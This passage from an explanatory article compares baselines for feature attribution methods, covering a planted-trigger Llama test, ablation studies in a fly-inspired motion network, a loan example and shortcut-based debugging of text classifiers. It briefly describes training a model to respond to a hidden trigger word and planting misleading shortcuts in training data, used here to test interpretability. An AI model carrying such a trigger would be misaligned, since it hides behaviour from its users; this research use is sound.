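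Lee and colleagues' test for language models depends less on this choice. They trained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle", so an attribution should single out that word. With an empty string or a space as the baseline, removing one token at a time scored 1.00 for the more reliable version of the model, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. They used the test to compare attribution methods, but it could also compare padding, zeros and spaces as baselines within one method.

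Katakam's benchmark has the same limitation. In its linear task, each feature's correct attribution is the size of its weight times its distance from the training average, as a share of the total across features. Katakam's method also uses the training average as its baseline. The features are rescaled to average zero, so a baseline of zeros is the same as a baseline of averages.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compares replacements more directly, although for connections inside a network instead of input features. The network estimates motion in a film, and its wiring follows the visual system of a fruit fly. In ten trained versions of the network, Dhawan removed each of the 604 types of connection in turn and measured the effect on the output. To remove a connection, Dhawan replaced its normal signal with zero, with its average signal over other films, or with its signal during a different task.

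Even the measured effects depended on the replacement. On average, only five to seven of the 20 most important connections under each replacement were the same under all three. Dhawan then compared the measured effects with attributions designed for a particular replacement. The table shows the rank correlations for a simple moving pattern. Attribution patching is a quick approximation based on gradients.

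| Attribution designed for | Effects measured with | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Zero | Signal from the other task | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Signal from the other task | Signal from the other task | 0.81 | 0.64 |

An attribution designed for zeros did well when Dhawan removed connections by setting them to zero and badly when Dhawan used other replacements. The deletion test has the same circularity, but in this network the effect of removing each individual connection is known. Dhawan treats the replacements as different causal questions, so the high correlations when the attribution and the removal use the same replacement don't show that one replacement is better than another.

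The mismatch mattered much less for finding the most important connections. In every row, a connection from the true top 20 ranked above one from outside it more than 91 per cent of the time. The choice of replacement may therefore matter little to someone who only needs a rough list of important parts, at least in this network.

Dhawan also found that a test can rule a replacement out. A fourth option was to replace each connection's signal with its average over the same film that the network was watching. With this replacement, the network typically seemed to need only four or five intact connections. In most cases, these didn't form any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the information about the film must have come from the replacement. Similar checks could catch a generative model that fills the snow back in behind a husky.

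Knowing the exact equations doesn't show which baseline is better either. Higgs and colleagues knew them for the Lorenz system and still concluded that neither of two baselines gave a wrong picture.

### Success at a stated task

The remaining option is to test whether an attribution helps someone perform a task. Sarpong and Commey say that tests with experts on real tasks are rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran one such test, which included professional fraud analysts, and found that none of the Shapley explanations reliably improved accuracy.

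A task can rank baselines if it has a clear measure of success. Suppose the rejected loan applicant with income 4 and debts 3 wants to pass with the smallest possible change. She changes the feature that counts most against her to its baseline value.

| Baseline (income, debts) | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form (0, 0) | Pay off all 3 units of debt | 12 |
| Average applicant (5, 2) | Earn 1 more unit | 9 |
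| Pass-mark applicant (4, 2) | Pay off 1 unit of debt | 8 |

All three changes get her the loan, but she pays off three times as much debt when the baseline is the blank form as when it is the pass-mark applicant. The pass-mark applicant is therefore the better of the two baselines for this task.

Baselines could also be compared on a model debugging task. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers add a misleading shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. They then check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. Repeating this test with several baselines and a single attribution method would avoid part of the circularity, because the researchers know from the model's behaviour which word should rank highest, though not how much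 credit it should get.

A baseline that works well for one task can work badly for another. Comparing a rejected applicant with a successful one from the same district might give her useful advice about her debts, but it would hide a penalty for her district from an auditor.
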